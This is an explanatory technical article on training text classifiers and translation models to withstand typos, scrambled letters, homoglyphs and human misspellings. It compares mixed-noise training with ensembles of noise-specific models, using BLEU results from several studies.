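# Training text models on several kinds of noise, and combining models specialised by noise type

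## Kinds of text noise and the two defences

Text noise is any change to the characters or words a computer receives that usually still lets a human reader recover the meaning. Typing slips, misspellings, scanning errors and deliberate disguises all produce it. Programs that translate, classify or filter text usually learn from clean examples, and a few changed letters can turn a correct output into a wrong one. To guard against this, engineers can train one model on text with many kinds of noise, or train a separate model for each kind and combine the results. Both methods use only the kinds of noise that somebody thought of beforehand, so the main question is how well they protect against kinds that were absent from training.

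### What noise looks like

The table shows seven alterations of the sentence "The noise woke the doctor". The rules for the swap, the two scrambles and the keyboard slip come from *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017).

| Noise type | Altered sentence | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Letter swap | The nosie wkoe the dcotor | Two neighbouring letters change places, once per word; first and last letters stay |
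| Middle scramble | The nisoe wkoe the dtcoor | All letters except the first and last take a random order |
| Full scramble | heT iones ekwo eht rodcto | All letters of every word take a random order |
| Keyboard slip | Thr noide wokr tge dictor | One letter per word gives way to a neighbouring key |
| Human misspelling | The noize woke the docter | A person's own error |
| Homoglyph | The nоise woke the dоctor | A Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin "o" in "noise" and the first "o" in "doctor" |
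| Synonym replacement | The sound woke the physician | Words of similar meaning replace the originals |

Each row is one noise type, meaning one rule or source of alteration. Synthetic noise consists of errors that a program generates, and natural noise consists of errors that people made in real text. The boundary is not always clear. Belinkov and Bisk collected human errors from sources such as Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' essays, then inserted them into clean sentences, replacing every word for which they had a recorded error. The resulting text has natural misspellings at an unnatural density, since no writer gets every such word wrong.

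Noise types that work by a similar mechanism form a noise family. Swaps, scrambles, slips, insertions and deletions rearrange, replace, add or remove ordinary letters. Homoglyphs are characters that look the same on a screen but are stored as different numbers under the Unicode standard, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "o". *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists two related types: invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, and control characters that reverse the order in which text appears.

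Other kinds of noise replace whole words or paraphrase whole sentences, which can change the meaning. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced randomly chosen words with the words that had the closest word vectors, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. In one of their examples, "microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops".

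### Why a small edit does so much damage

Most language models process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up a learned vector for each one. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The tokeniser therefore keeps frequent words whole and splits rare strings into fragments.

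A misspelled word is a rare string, so a tokeniser may split it into pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of "doctor", which GPT-4o's tokeniser keeps as one token. The same tokeniser splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama-3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". The model has a well-trained vector for "doctor", but it must now get the meaning from pieces that mostly occur inside other words. Some pieces are so rare that their vectors have had little training. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is a single token, but adding a third "s" splits it into "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is one of these rare pieces. A homoglyph has a similar effect, because "doctor" with a Cyrillic letter in it doesn't match the vocabulary entry for the Latin word.

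Typos do not always split a word into more tokens. A vocabulary built from web pages may contain the common typo "teh" as a single token, and a slip from "week" to "weak" can replace one whole token with another that has the wrong meaning. Tokenisers that work on single bytes avoid fragmentation altogether, since swapping two letters only reorders bytes already in the vocabulary, but they turn each sentence into a much longer sequence.

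Some older systems build a word's representation from its characters, and noise harms them by a different mechanism. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, describe a widely used design, the character convolutional network. Each character has a vector. A filter, which is a small grid of learned weights, slides along the word and computes a score for every window of w consecutive characters:

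score at position i = tanh(⟨C[i … i+w−1], H⟩ + b)

C[i … i+w−1] holds the character vectors in the window, H is the filter, b is a constant, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The network keeps only each filter's highest score along the word, so each filter in effect detects one short letter sequence anywhere in the word.

With filters three letters wide, the windows of "doctor" are "doc", "oct", "cto" and "tor". Swapping two letters to make "dcotor" changes them to "dco", "cot", "oto" and "tor", so only "tor" is left from the original four. The keyboard slip "dictor" keeps two. Belinkov and Bisk used filters six characters wide, so a single swap in the middle of a word this length disturbs every window.

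### Random noise and attacks

A program can apply any rule in the table and accept whatever comes out. Salman and colleagues describe an attack as having three components: a goal function that checks whether the altered text now gets a wrong answer, constraints that limit the permitted edits, and a search method that tries possibilities until one satisfies both. Random noise has no goal function or search. In their spam study, the constraints on visible edits allow changes only to 500 frequent spam keywords, with at most one character changed in each, and protect web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Protecting these is realistic because scammers earn nothing from a message with a broken link.

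How well an attacker can search depends on their access to the model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters, from black-box attackers, who have only partial information about its inner workings. Attacks on text are often black-box, with the attacker submitting texts and reading the answers. Wu and colleagues, for instance, removed each word of a passage in turn and recorded how the model's confidence changed, which shows the words the answer depends on. TextFooler, the attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), also ranks words by importance. It skips function words such as "the", collects the closest synonyms of each remaining word above a similarity threshold, and substitutes them starting with the most important word.

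A linear model offers the simplest explanation of why searching should matter so much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out this case for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε moves the output furthest by pushing every value in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Random pushes of the same size mostly cancel each other, and their expected effect is zero. Text does not permit such fine adjustments, but something similar probably holds, because many random edits fall on words that hardly affect the decision, while an attacker can target the words that do. A model that copes with random letter swaps may therefore still fail on swaps chosen by an attacker.

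### Training on altered text

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ so as to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct answer y. Adversarial training adds altered text to this calculation:

total loss = α · L(f(x; θ), y) + (1 − α) · L(f(x′; θ), y)

Here f(x; θ) is the model's output for the clean text x, and x′ is an altered version of x. The weight α ranges from 1, which gives ordinary training, to 0, which trains the model on altered text alone. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.5. *Adapters Mixup* (Nguyen and Le, 2024) gives a version for text classifiers in which the second term is a maximum over all permitted alterations, so x′ is the most damaging one. With random noise, x′ is whatever the noise rule produces.

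Many experiments on text do not set α, but the mix of clean and noisy text in the training data has the same effect. Belinkov and Bisk replaced their clean training set with a noisy one, which corresponds to α = 0. Salman and colleagues kept the clean messages and added altered ones.

The same y appears in both terms, so the method assumes that altering the text leaves the correct answer unchanged. This assumption is safe for a swapped letter but doubtful for "insects conservative troops", and a model that trains on enough such pairs learns from wrong labels.

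### One model or several

Mixed-noise training applies this recipe to a single model and draws x′ from several noise types. Belinkov and Bisk picked one type uniformly at random for each training sentence, so no sentence contained two types. With k types, training then minimises the average of k losses, though some researchers minimise the largest instead. The model takes no more compute to run than before. However, all noise types share the same parameters, so fitting one can interfere with fitting another, and adding a new type requires another round of training.

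The other defence is to train a separate model for each noise type. Training and storing a full copy of a large model for every type takes a lot of compute and storage, so some designs train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the rest of the model fixed. The system then needs a way to get one answer from several models.

Voting is the simplest way to combine models. Salman and colleagues define three rules for a group of spam detectors. Minority voting requires only one vote for "spam", majority voting requires more than half, and consensus requires all of them. Under the minority rule, a spammer must get past every detector, but a single mistaken detector is enough to block a legitimate message. Under consensus, a legitimate message is blocked only if every detector is mistaken, but a spammer needs to get past only one. When the output is a phrase, voting can be done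 word by word. Wu and colleagues kept each word that appeared in at least two of three models' answers.

Averaging can combine either the models' outputs or their weights. Averaging the weights θ₁ and θ₂ of two models produces a single model to run, with weights βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂ for some β between 0 and 1. Weight averaging works only when θ₁ and θ₂ are close to each other, which is one reason for using adapters.

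Routing means estimating which type of noise an input contains and sending it to the matching model. A softer version sets the averaging weights separately for each input. Nguyen and Le base these weights on how uncertain the models' predictions are.

A mixed-noise model helps with noise absent from training only if it has learned something more general than the edits it was trained on, such as relying on the surrounding words. A vote can succeed if enough members happen to resist the new noise, and under the minority rule one is enough. A router has no model trained on that noise to choose, so its result depends on which model it picks.

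### Three meanings of "ensemble"

Researchers use the word "ensemble" for three different things, which causes confusion. Belinkov and Bisk use it for a single model trained on mixed noise, because the training set contains several types of noise.

Tramèr and colleagues also produce one final model, but they use an ensemble of other models to supply training examples. In their image experiments, a model trained on attacks against itself could lower its loss by weakening those attacks, without becoming harder to attack by other means. They therefore added adversarial examples built against separate, already trained models, whose parameters the new model could not influence.

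In the third and most common sense, an ensemble is several trained models whose outputs or weights are combined, as in the vote used by Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues as a precedent, as do Belinkov and Bisk, but neither paper does what Tramèr and colleagues describe. From here on, "ensemble" has only the third sense.

### Testing on noise left out of training

Testing a model on new sentences with familiar noise only measures how well it has learned to handle that noise. To find out whether it can handle other kinds, researchers test it on held-out noise, meaning one or more noise types left out of training.

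The distance between the training noise and the held-out noise then matters. Salman and colleagues trained a spam filter on messages with inserted letters or invisible characters and tested it on seven other attacks. They put five of these in the same class as letter insertion and the other two, homoglyphs and reordered text, in a different class. This division is debatable, and any claim that robustness stays within a class depends on it. The same-class group includes replacing whole words with similar ones, which has little in common with inserting a letter. Invisible characters, which the filter did see in training, work through Unicode codes much as homoglyphs do.

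Comparing a model's score on a held-out noise type with that of a model trained without noise also shows how much the noise training helped. Comparing it with the score of a model trained on the held-out type shows how large a gap remains. A held-out score needs both comparisons.

The basic measure for classifiers is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered text. Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs the model classifies correctly under every noise type tested, and it can be well below the accuracy under each type alone. If a model classifies 80% of inputs correctly under each of two noise types, its worst-case accuracy can be as low as 60%.

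A sentence has many acceptable translations, so researchers usually score translation systems with BLEU. It measures how many sequences of one to four words the output shares with a human translation, and it penalises output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and can be compared fairly only between systems tested on the same sentences.

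## A translation model trained on three kinds of noise

In 2017 Belinkov and Bisk trained the same translation model on single noise types, on pairs of them and on three together, then tested every version on every type. Much of the later work on noisy translation starts from this study. It bears directly on the choice between one model and several because it reports scores for both noise-specific and mixed-noise models. The results also include a test on noise types left out of training, which Belinkov and Bisk discuss only briefly.

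### The translators and the noise

The task was to translate transcripts of TED talks into English from French, German and Czech, with training sets of about 235,000, 210,000 and 122,000 sentences respectively. Belinkov and Bisk used two existing translators for German and Czech: Nematus, which works on byte-pair tokens, and char2char, which works on single characters. They trained a third, charCNN, for all three languages. It uses the character convolutional network described earlier, with character vectors of 25 numbers and 1,000 filters, each six characters wide. A recurrent network, which processes the words in order, turns the resulting word vectors into English. Belinkov and Bisk trained only charCNN and a simplified variant of it on noise, so the results provide little evidence about other designs.

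The study calls the letter swap Swap, the middle scramble Mid, the full scramble Rand, the keyboard slip Key and human misspellings Nat. The synthetic rules alter every word they can, although Swap and Mid skip words of fewer than four letters. Nat uses lists of recorded errors, which cover 65,156 words in French, 6,036 in Czech and only 1,344 in German, with between two and three errors per word on average. Even so, the lists are enough to alter 40% to 51% of the running words in the test texts.

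The training and test errors came from the same lists. Many of the misspellings in the test therefore also appear in the training data for a model trained on Nat, and Belinkov and Bisk report that words unseen in training are about as common in the misspelled test text as in the clean one. A high score on Nat shows that the model has learned the list, but the experiment doesn't test whether it could handle a misspelling missing from the list.

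Without noise training, all three translators did badly. The French charCNN fell from 42.54 BLEU on clean text to 17.42 on Nat and 1.71 on Rand. The German Nematus fell from 34.22 to 0.61 on keyboard slips. Spell checking recovered only part of the loss in French. Google Translate scored 43.3 on clean French and 16.7 on misspelled French, or 21.4 when Google's spell checker was run first. In Czech, the spell checker lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2. These results are for 2017 translators. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found much smaller losses in large recent models without special noise training.

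### What mixing gains and costs

Drawing one noise type per training sentence had a close precedent. Some months earlier, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) had also mixed noise types sentence by sentence in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, using swaps, scrambles and randomly replaced letters. The table gives the French charCNN scores in BLEU, with a row for each model and a column for each test text.

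| Training text | Clean | Key | Nat | Swap | Mid | Rand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 8.26 | 17.42 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 15.03 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 4.85 | 16.43 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 23.20 |
| Mid | 42.46 | 6.20 | 18.22 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 25.77 |
| Rand | 39.53 | 3.11 | 16.63 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 29.60 |
| Key | 38.49 | 38.88 | 16.86 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 19.10 |
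| Nat | 28.77 | 6.61 | 36.00 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 15.54 |
| Rand + Key | 39.23 | 38.22 | 18.71 | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 35.51 |
| Rand + Nat | 36.86 | 6.67 | 33.89 | 38.95 | 38.44 | 38.63 | 32.24 |
| Key + Nat | 38.47 | 38.62 | 34.66 | 17.33 | 10.54 | 1.52 | 23.52 |
| Rand + Key + Nat | 36.97 | 35.25 | 31.77 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.70 |

The model trained on all three kinds of noise has the best average, 35.70, against 29.60 for the best single-noise model. But the average is a poor guide because three of its six columns are forms of scrambling, which raises the averages of all models trained on Rand. This is why Rand + Key comes within 0.2 points of the top despite scoring only 18.71 on human misspellings. An equally weighted average of Rand, Key and Nat alone is 34.6 for the three-way model and 32.0 for Rand + Key. The lowest score in each row is stronger evidence for mixing, since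 the three-way model never scores below 31.77 and every other model in the table scores 19 or lower on at least one test.

On each of the three noises, however, the three-way model scores lower than the model trained on that noise alone, by 3.1 points on Rand, 3.6 on Key and 4.2 on Nat. The three kinds of noise may interfere with each other, or the gap may arise because the mixed training set was no larger than the others, so each kind of noise got only a third of the sentences. The experiment can't separate these explanations; doing so would take a mixed set three times the size. The scores for pairs suggest that French scrambles and keyboard slips can be learned together with little loss, since the Rand + Key model is less than one point behind the noise-specific model on either. Most of the loss appears when human misspellings are added.

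Mixing also lowered the score on clean text, from 42.54 to 36.97 in French, from 34.79 to 31.29 in German and from 25.99 to 21.30 in Czech. Training on Nat alone lowered the French clean score much more, to 28.77. This is probably because Nat replaces a listed word every time it occurs, so the training text almost never contains the correct spelling, and the few recorded errors give little information about it. Adding Key to Nat raised the French clean score to 38.47.

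Part of this loss on clean text is avoidable. Heigold and colleagues took a German-English translator already trained on clean text and continued its training on a mixture in which half the sentences were clean. The character-based version's score on clean text fell only from 30.7 to 30.6, while its score on scrambled words rose from 5.4 to 20.0. The version that used byte-pair tokens lost 1.2 points on clean text and scored only 9.4 on scrambled words.

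A model with a BLEU score in the thirties can still make serious mistakes. Belinkov and Bisk tested their models on a German version of a well-known internet text that scrambles the middle letters of its words and explains that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter. The clean-trained charCNN produced a sentence about "a little bit of crude oil". The mixed-noise model produced "it doesn't matter which" but then wrote "technology" where the German has "order".

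### How good a router would have to be

The noise-specific models score best on their own noise but fail on almost everything else, so an ensemble of them would depend on a router. Belinkov and Bisk did not build one, but we can roughly estimate from their scores how accurate it would need to be.

Take the French models trained on Rand, Key and Nat. On their own noise they score 39.73, 38.88 and 36.00, an average of 38.2. On the other two kinds they average 7.6. The three-way mixed model averages 34.6 over the same three tests. If the router picks the right model with probability p, and a wrong pick is equally likely to be either of the other two, the ensemble's expected score is

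38.2p + 7.6(1 − p)

Setting this equal to 34.6 gives p = (34.6 − 7.6) / (38.2 − 7.6) ≈ 0.88. The router has to choose correctly about 88% of the time to match the single mixed-noise model, and a perfect router would score 3.6 points higher than that model. The German scores also give 88%, and the Czech scores give 80%.

The accuracy the router needs depends on the type of noise. Scrambled sentences score only about 1 when sent to the wrong model, so the router must recognise 92% of them to break even. Misspelled sentences still score nearly 17 with either of the wrong models, so the router needs to recognise only 78% of them.

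The calculation is only illustrative. BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set before computing a score, so the score of a set with some misrouted sentences is not the average of two separate scores. The formula also treats the router's mistakes as random. A real router would probably make most of its mistakes on lightly altered sentences, where the wrong model does less harm, so the break-even point would be lower.

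Reaching 88% looks easy in this test, since each noisy sentence contains a single type of noise spread over many of its words. Full scrambling is especially hard to mistake for anything else. Noise in ordinary writing is harder to identify, because a sentence may contain only one typo, and "thr" could be either a typing slip or a mistaken belief about how to spell "the".

### Leaving one kind out

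Each model trained on two of the three kinds of noise can be tested on the third, which gives a small leave-one-out test. The next table shows each model's score on the kind left out of its training, alongside the two baselines.

| Omitted kind | Language | Trained on clean text | Trained on the other two kinds | Trained on the omitted kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | French | 8.26 | 6.67 | 38.88 |
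| Key | German | 6.40 | 4.77 | 33.28 |
| Key | Czech | 7.13 | 5.89 | 22.80 |
| Rand | French | 1.71 | 1.52 | 39.73 |
| Rand | German | 1.02 | 1.53 | 33.56 |
| Rand | Czech | 1.50 | 1.40 | 23.47 |
| Nat | French | 17.42 | 18.71 | 36.00 |
| Nat | German | 14.02 | 15.59 | 34.59 |
| Nat | Czech | 10.20 | 8.72 | 21.64 |

Training on two kinds of noise gave almost no protection against the third. In six of the nine cases, the model trained on two kinds scored slightly lower than the model trained without noise, and the largest gain was 1.6 points out of a possible 20 or so. Belinkov and Bisk report one score per model, with no spread over repeated runs, so the small differences in either direction may be chance, but the size of the remaining gap is not in doubt.

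Training on one kind of scramble helps with only some of the others. A French model trained on Rand scores 39.46 on Swap and 39.13 on Mid, nearly as well as on Rand, but a model trained on Mid scores only 3.36 on Rand. Unlike Rand, Mid keeps the first and last letters in place (and leaves very short words alone), so a model trained on it can learn to rely on those letters. Training on noise from the same family was therefore not enough, because the training noise also had to be at least as severe as the test noise and remove whatever clue the test noise removes.

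A similar argument may explain why the model trained on scrambles (Rand) scored 3.11 on keyboard slips (Key), below the clean-trained model's 8.26. Scrambling changes only the order of a word's letters, so a model trained on Rand has to identify words by which letters they contain. A keyboard slip replaces one of those letters, which damages the only information this model has learned to use. Heigold and colleagues draw the same distinction between edits that disturb order and edits that add false letters. In their tests of a program that labels words with their grammatical categories, training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambled words by about ten percentage points and slightly lowered it on replaced letters. Training on replaced letters helped with swaps and scrambles too.

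How far these failures generalise depends on how severe the noise was. The synthetic rules alter nearly every word, so a model can't use the surrounding words to work out a damaged one. Bergmanis, Stafanovičs and Pinnis (2020), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation*, ran a milder version with ten noise types. They translated Latvian into English, kept a clean copy of all the training text alongside the noisy copy, and used letter edits that lowered the score of a model trained on clean text by only one or two BLEU points.

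Under these conditions, training on one kind of letter edit helped with others. On swapped letters, the clean-trained model scored 19.5, a model trained on keyboard slips scored 20.9, and one trained on swaps scored 21.7. For two of the ten types, deleted and inserted letters, training on swaps worked slightly better than training on the matching type. Training on letter edits helped much less with other kinds of noise. Removing the marks from Latvian letters, so that "jūra" becomes "jura", cut the clean-trained model's score from 21.4 to 9.3. Training on swaps raised that only to 12.1, while training on text without the marks raised it to 21.2. On text without punctuation, training on such text recovered 3.5 points, but no model trained on another type of noise gained more than half a point.

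Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested the three-way mix on a further kind of noise. They generated Rand, Key and Nat with Belinkov and Bisk's script and retrained the same type of translator on the same TED corpus. As before, the French mixed-noise model scored two to three points below each noise-specific model, and the router calculation gives 89% for the new French scores.

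The new noise consisted of random letter replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps, in proportions estimated from human errors. The French mixed-noise model scored 12.05 on this noise, compared with 6.85 for a model trained on clean text and 32.62 for a model trained on the new noise itself. Training on three kinds of noise therefore closed about a fifth of the gap, and the German and Czech results are similar. None of the models trained on two kinds of noise did as well on the kind left out of their training, although the new noise overlaps with the mixed-noise model's training noise, since a keyboard slip is one sort of replacement.

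Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested the models against a white-box attack, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible edit would raise the loss, then makes the most damaging edit to every word. The French mixed-noise model scored 7.08 under this attack. A model trained on such attacks scored 31.94, and it scored 31.18 on keyboard slips, though it had never trained on them as such. It scored only 7.78 on full scrambles, so training on these attacks also protected the model against a weaker form of the same edits, but against little else.

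### Why human misspellings were so hard

None of the models trained only on synthetic noise did well on Nat. To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 German errors by hand. They attributed 34% to the sound of the language, such as "Tut" spelled with a final "d", and 32% to omitted letters, as in "Babysiter". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and inserted letters. None of the four synthetic rules deletes a letter or follows pronunciation. They concluded that producing good artificial errors would probably require explicit knowledge of sounds and grammar.

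With only 40 errors, a figure like 34% has a margin of about 15 percentage points either way, so the sample can't show which of the two main causes is more common, though both are clearly common. The conclusion about linguistic knowledge is also questionable. Ebrahimi and colleagues classified the errors in the same lists by the edit that would produce them, and found that replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps account for 80% of the German errors, 70% of the French and 64% of the Czech. "Tud" has a phonetic cause, but a program that replaces letters at random will sometimes produce it. The more obvious gap in the training noise was the lack of deletions and insertions. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports large gains on human misspellings from adding them.

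### A model that ignores letter order

Noise training is not the only way to make a translator indifferent to scrambling. Belinkov and Bisk also built the indifference into the design. Their meanChar model represents a word of n letters by the average of its letter vectors:

word vector = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so "noise", "nosie" and "iones" all get the same vector. A drawback is that real words that are anagrams of each other also get the same vector. Trained on clean text, meanChar scored 34.26 on French whether or not the words were scrambled. The clean-trained charCNN scored higher on clean text, at 42.54, but only 1.71 on fully scrambled words. In Czech, where word endings carry a lot of the grammar, meanChar failed even on clean text, scoring 3.73.

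Noise training gave meanChar inconsistent results. A French model trained on keyboard slips (Key) scored 29.75 on that noise, but the German one scored only 8.84. When trained on the French three-way mix, meanChar scored just 3.10 on scrambled text, 3.28 on Key and 2.76 on Nat, while charCNN stayed above 31 with the same training. Averaging letters may be too simple a method to make a model robust to several kinds of noise at once.

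The other French scores make this doubtful. Because meanChar can't distinguish scrambled text from clean text, adding Rand to its training data amounts to adding clean sentences. Trained on Key + Nat, it scored 31.30 on scrambled text, 26.94 on Key and 24.24 on Nat. With Rand added, all three scores fell to about 3, which is hard to explain by the addition of clean sentences. Similarly, the model scored above 31 on scrambled text after training on clean text alone or on Key alone, but only 13.60 after training on Rand + Key, which for meanChar is a mixture of the two. Training runs that didn't converge would explain these scores better than a limit of the design. The comparison still suggests that charCNN is the more dependable model to train on mixed noise, but it doesn't show how complex a model must be.

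### How one network holds several kinds of robustness

charCNN's success on scrambled words is surprising because its filters respond to letter sequences. Belinkov and Bisk suspected that different filters become robust to different kinds of noise. A filter can ignore letter order if it gives the same weights to all six of its positions, because it then adds up the letters in its window, whereas a filter with unequal weights responds to a particular pattern.

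They tested the idea by measuring how much the weights vary from position to position. Each filter H is a grid with six positions and 25 rows, one row for each number in a character vector. For each row d, they computed the variance of the six weights and averaged it over all filters:

v(d) = (1/1000) · Σₖ Var(Hₖ[1, d], …, Hₖ[6, d])

Here k runs from 1 to 1,000, giving 25 averages for each trained model. The averages were close to zero in the models trained on Rand, which means that the weights were nearly equal and training had turned charCNN into something like meanChar. They were much higher in the models trained on Key or Nat. In all three languages, the averages for the mixed-noise models were in between, and so was their spread.

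This is good evidence that training on scrambles flattens the filters. It can't show that different filters in the mixed-noise model specialise in different kinds of noise, because the variances are averaged over all the filters. If 500 filters had a variance of 0 and the other 500 a variance of 0.2, the average would be 0.1, the same as if all 1,000 had a variance of 0.1 and none had specialised. The variances of the individual filters would help to distinguish these cases, since specialisation should produce two clusters. A more direct test would be to switch off the flattest filters and see whether the model loses its resistance to scrambling but keeps its resistance to keyboard slips.

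Researchers have since run this more direct kind of test on transformers, which replaced recurrent networks in translation. A transformer has many attention heads, components that pass information between the words of a sentence. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, put one wrong article, preposition or noun number into each sentence and followed the vector of the wrong word through the layers of four translation models. A simple classifier could detect the error more and more easily over roughly the first half of the layers, while the vector generally moved closer to that of the correct word. They switched off one head at a time to identify the heads that contribute most to this correction, and found that models fine-tuned on such errors relied on those heads more. However, they fine-tuned each model on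 only one type of error, so the experiment doesn't show whether several kinds of robustness would share the same heads.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes how language models divide typo repair by layer rather than by noise type. Neurons in the early and late layers use nearby text, while those in the middle layers use the wider context. Switching off the components involved suggested that they also help recognise grammar and word forms in general.

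## Random character edits as training for real misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk's translation models trained only on synthetic noise did little better on human misspellings than models trained on clean text. In 2019 Karpukhin and colleagues used different edits and less noise, and got a large gain without adding any human errors to the training data. Human misspellings are the noise that most systems encounter, but few languages have good collections of them, so a defence that doesn't need such a collection would be very useful. How far the gain extends depends on whether it came from the particular edits, their amount, or their variety.

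### Four edits, with most words left alone

Karpukhin and colleagues used the same TED talks and three source languages as the earlier study. Their translator was a transformer that read each source word through a character convolutional network. They left each word of the training text unchanged with probability 0.6 and otherwise made one of four edits, each with probability 0.1. For the word "doctor", the edits could delete a letter ("docor"), insert a random letter ("doxctor"), replace a letter with a random one ("doctoz") or swap two neighbouring letters ("dotcor").

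A ten-word sentence therefore contains about four altered words, often altered by different rules. Belinkov and Bisk applied one rule to each sentence and altered every word it could apply to. They also made one fixed noisy copy of the training text, whereas Karpukhin and colleagues drew new edits on every pass through the data. Their model was trained on each common word many times in its correct form and in many different altered forms.

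Only the test data contained human misspellings. As in the earlier study, a program inserted recorded errors into clean sentences. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, call such text "hybrid" because people made the errors but a program placed them. Karpukhin and colleagues varied the chance of replacing a word that had a recorded misspelling from 6.25% to 100%. Many words have none, so even at 100% only a quarter to a half of the text changed.

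### How much of the loss came back

The table gives BLEU scores for a model trained on clean text and for the same model trained with the four random edits.

| Language | Words misspelled in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with random edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
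| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | +0.33 |
| French | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | +1.15 |
| French | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | +3.59 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | +7.95 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | −0.39 |
| Czech | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | −0.12 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | +0.60 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | +2.27 |

At the highest setting, misspellings lowered the clean-trained German model's score by 21.7 points, and training with random edits recovered 10.85 points, or 50% of the loss. The share recovered was 28% in French and 21% in Czech. By Ebrahimi and colleagues' count, simple letter edits also account for the largest share of the recorded errors in German and the smallest in Czech. We would expect this pattern if random edits help mainly with misspellings that a random edit could have produced, but three languages are too few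 to establish it. Many of the Czech errors are wrong word endings in learners' essays, and many of the French ones are wrong homophones or verb forms.

Karpukhin and colleagues didn't train a model on human misspellings for comparison. The closest substitute is the German translation model that Belinkov and Bisk trained on human errors. It scored 34.59 on text with about the same share of misspelled words, 11 points above the 23.34 in the table. The model had an older design, but its training and test errors came from the same list, so the 11-point gap probably overstates how much training on human errors would help with unfamiliar misspellings.

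Scores on clean text fell by less than one point in German and Czech and rose slightly in French. In the earlier study, mixed-noise training had lowered clean-text scores by 3.5 to 5.6 points. The difference is probably due to leaving 60% of the words intact, which kept correct spelling in the training data throughout.

Later work on other tasks also found that training on noisy text does little harm to accuracy. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that typographical noise in fine-tuning data mostly raised task accuracy a little. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) applied a random noise rule to half of the training messages and fine-tuned Laya, an open-weight model that picks one answer from a list of options. Accuracy on noisy Portuguese messages rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, compared with 96.4% on clean ones, and accuracy on clean text did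 not fall. Their test noise seems to come from the same rules as their training noise, so the result is a weaker test of generalisation. Even so, training recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to noise.

### Which edits did the work

Karpukhin and colleagues measured what each edit contributes by training German models with only that edit and with all the edits except that one. They tested every model on text with the maximum number of misspellings. The second column is based on the assumption that the other three edits kept their 10% rate when one was left out.

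| Edits in training | Words altered in training | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.49 |
| Substitution only | 10% | 11.99 |
| Swap only | 10% | 14.04 |
| Insertion only | 10% | 15.00 |
| Deletion only | 10% | 17.39 |
| All except deletion | 30% | 14.96 |
| All except insertion | 30% | 18.81 |
| All except substitution | 30% | 20.23 |
| All except swap | 30% | 23.07 |
| All four | 40% | 23.34 |

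Deletion helps the most. It adds 4.90 points on its own, and removing it from the full mix lowers the score by 8.38. Insertion comes next, while removing swaps lowers the score by only 0.27. The French and Czech results follow the same trend.

In the table, the full mix beats the best single edit by six points, but this gain could come from either the variety of edits or the amount of noise. The models trained on one edit had noise in 10% of their training words, while the full-mix model had it in 40%. Training one model with deletions in 40% of the words and another with all four edits at 2.5% each would separate the two effects.

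The four models trained on three types of edit all had the same amount of noise in their training data, yet their scores range from 14.96 to 23.07. Only the choice of edits can explain this range, apart from chance, as each score comes from a single model. The model trained on every edit except deletion had three times as much noise as the model trained on deletion alone but scored 2.4 points lower, so the extra noise did not make up for leaving out deletion.

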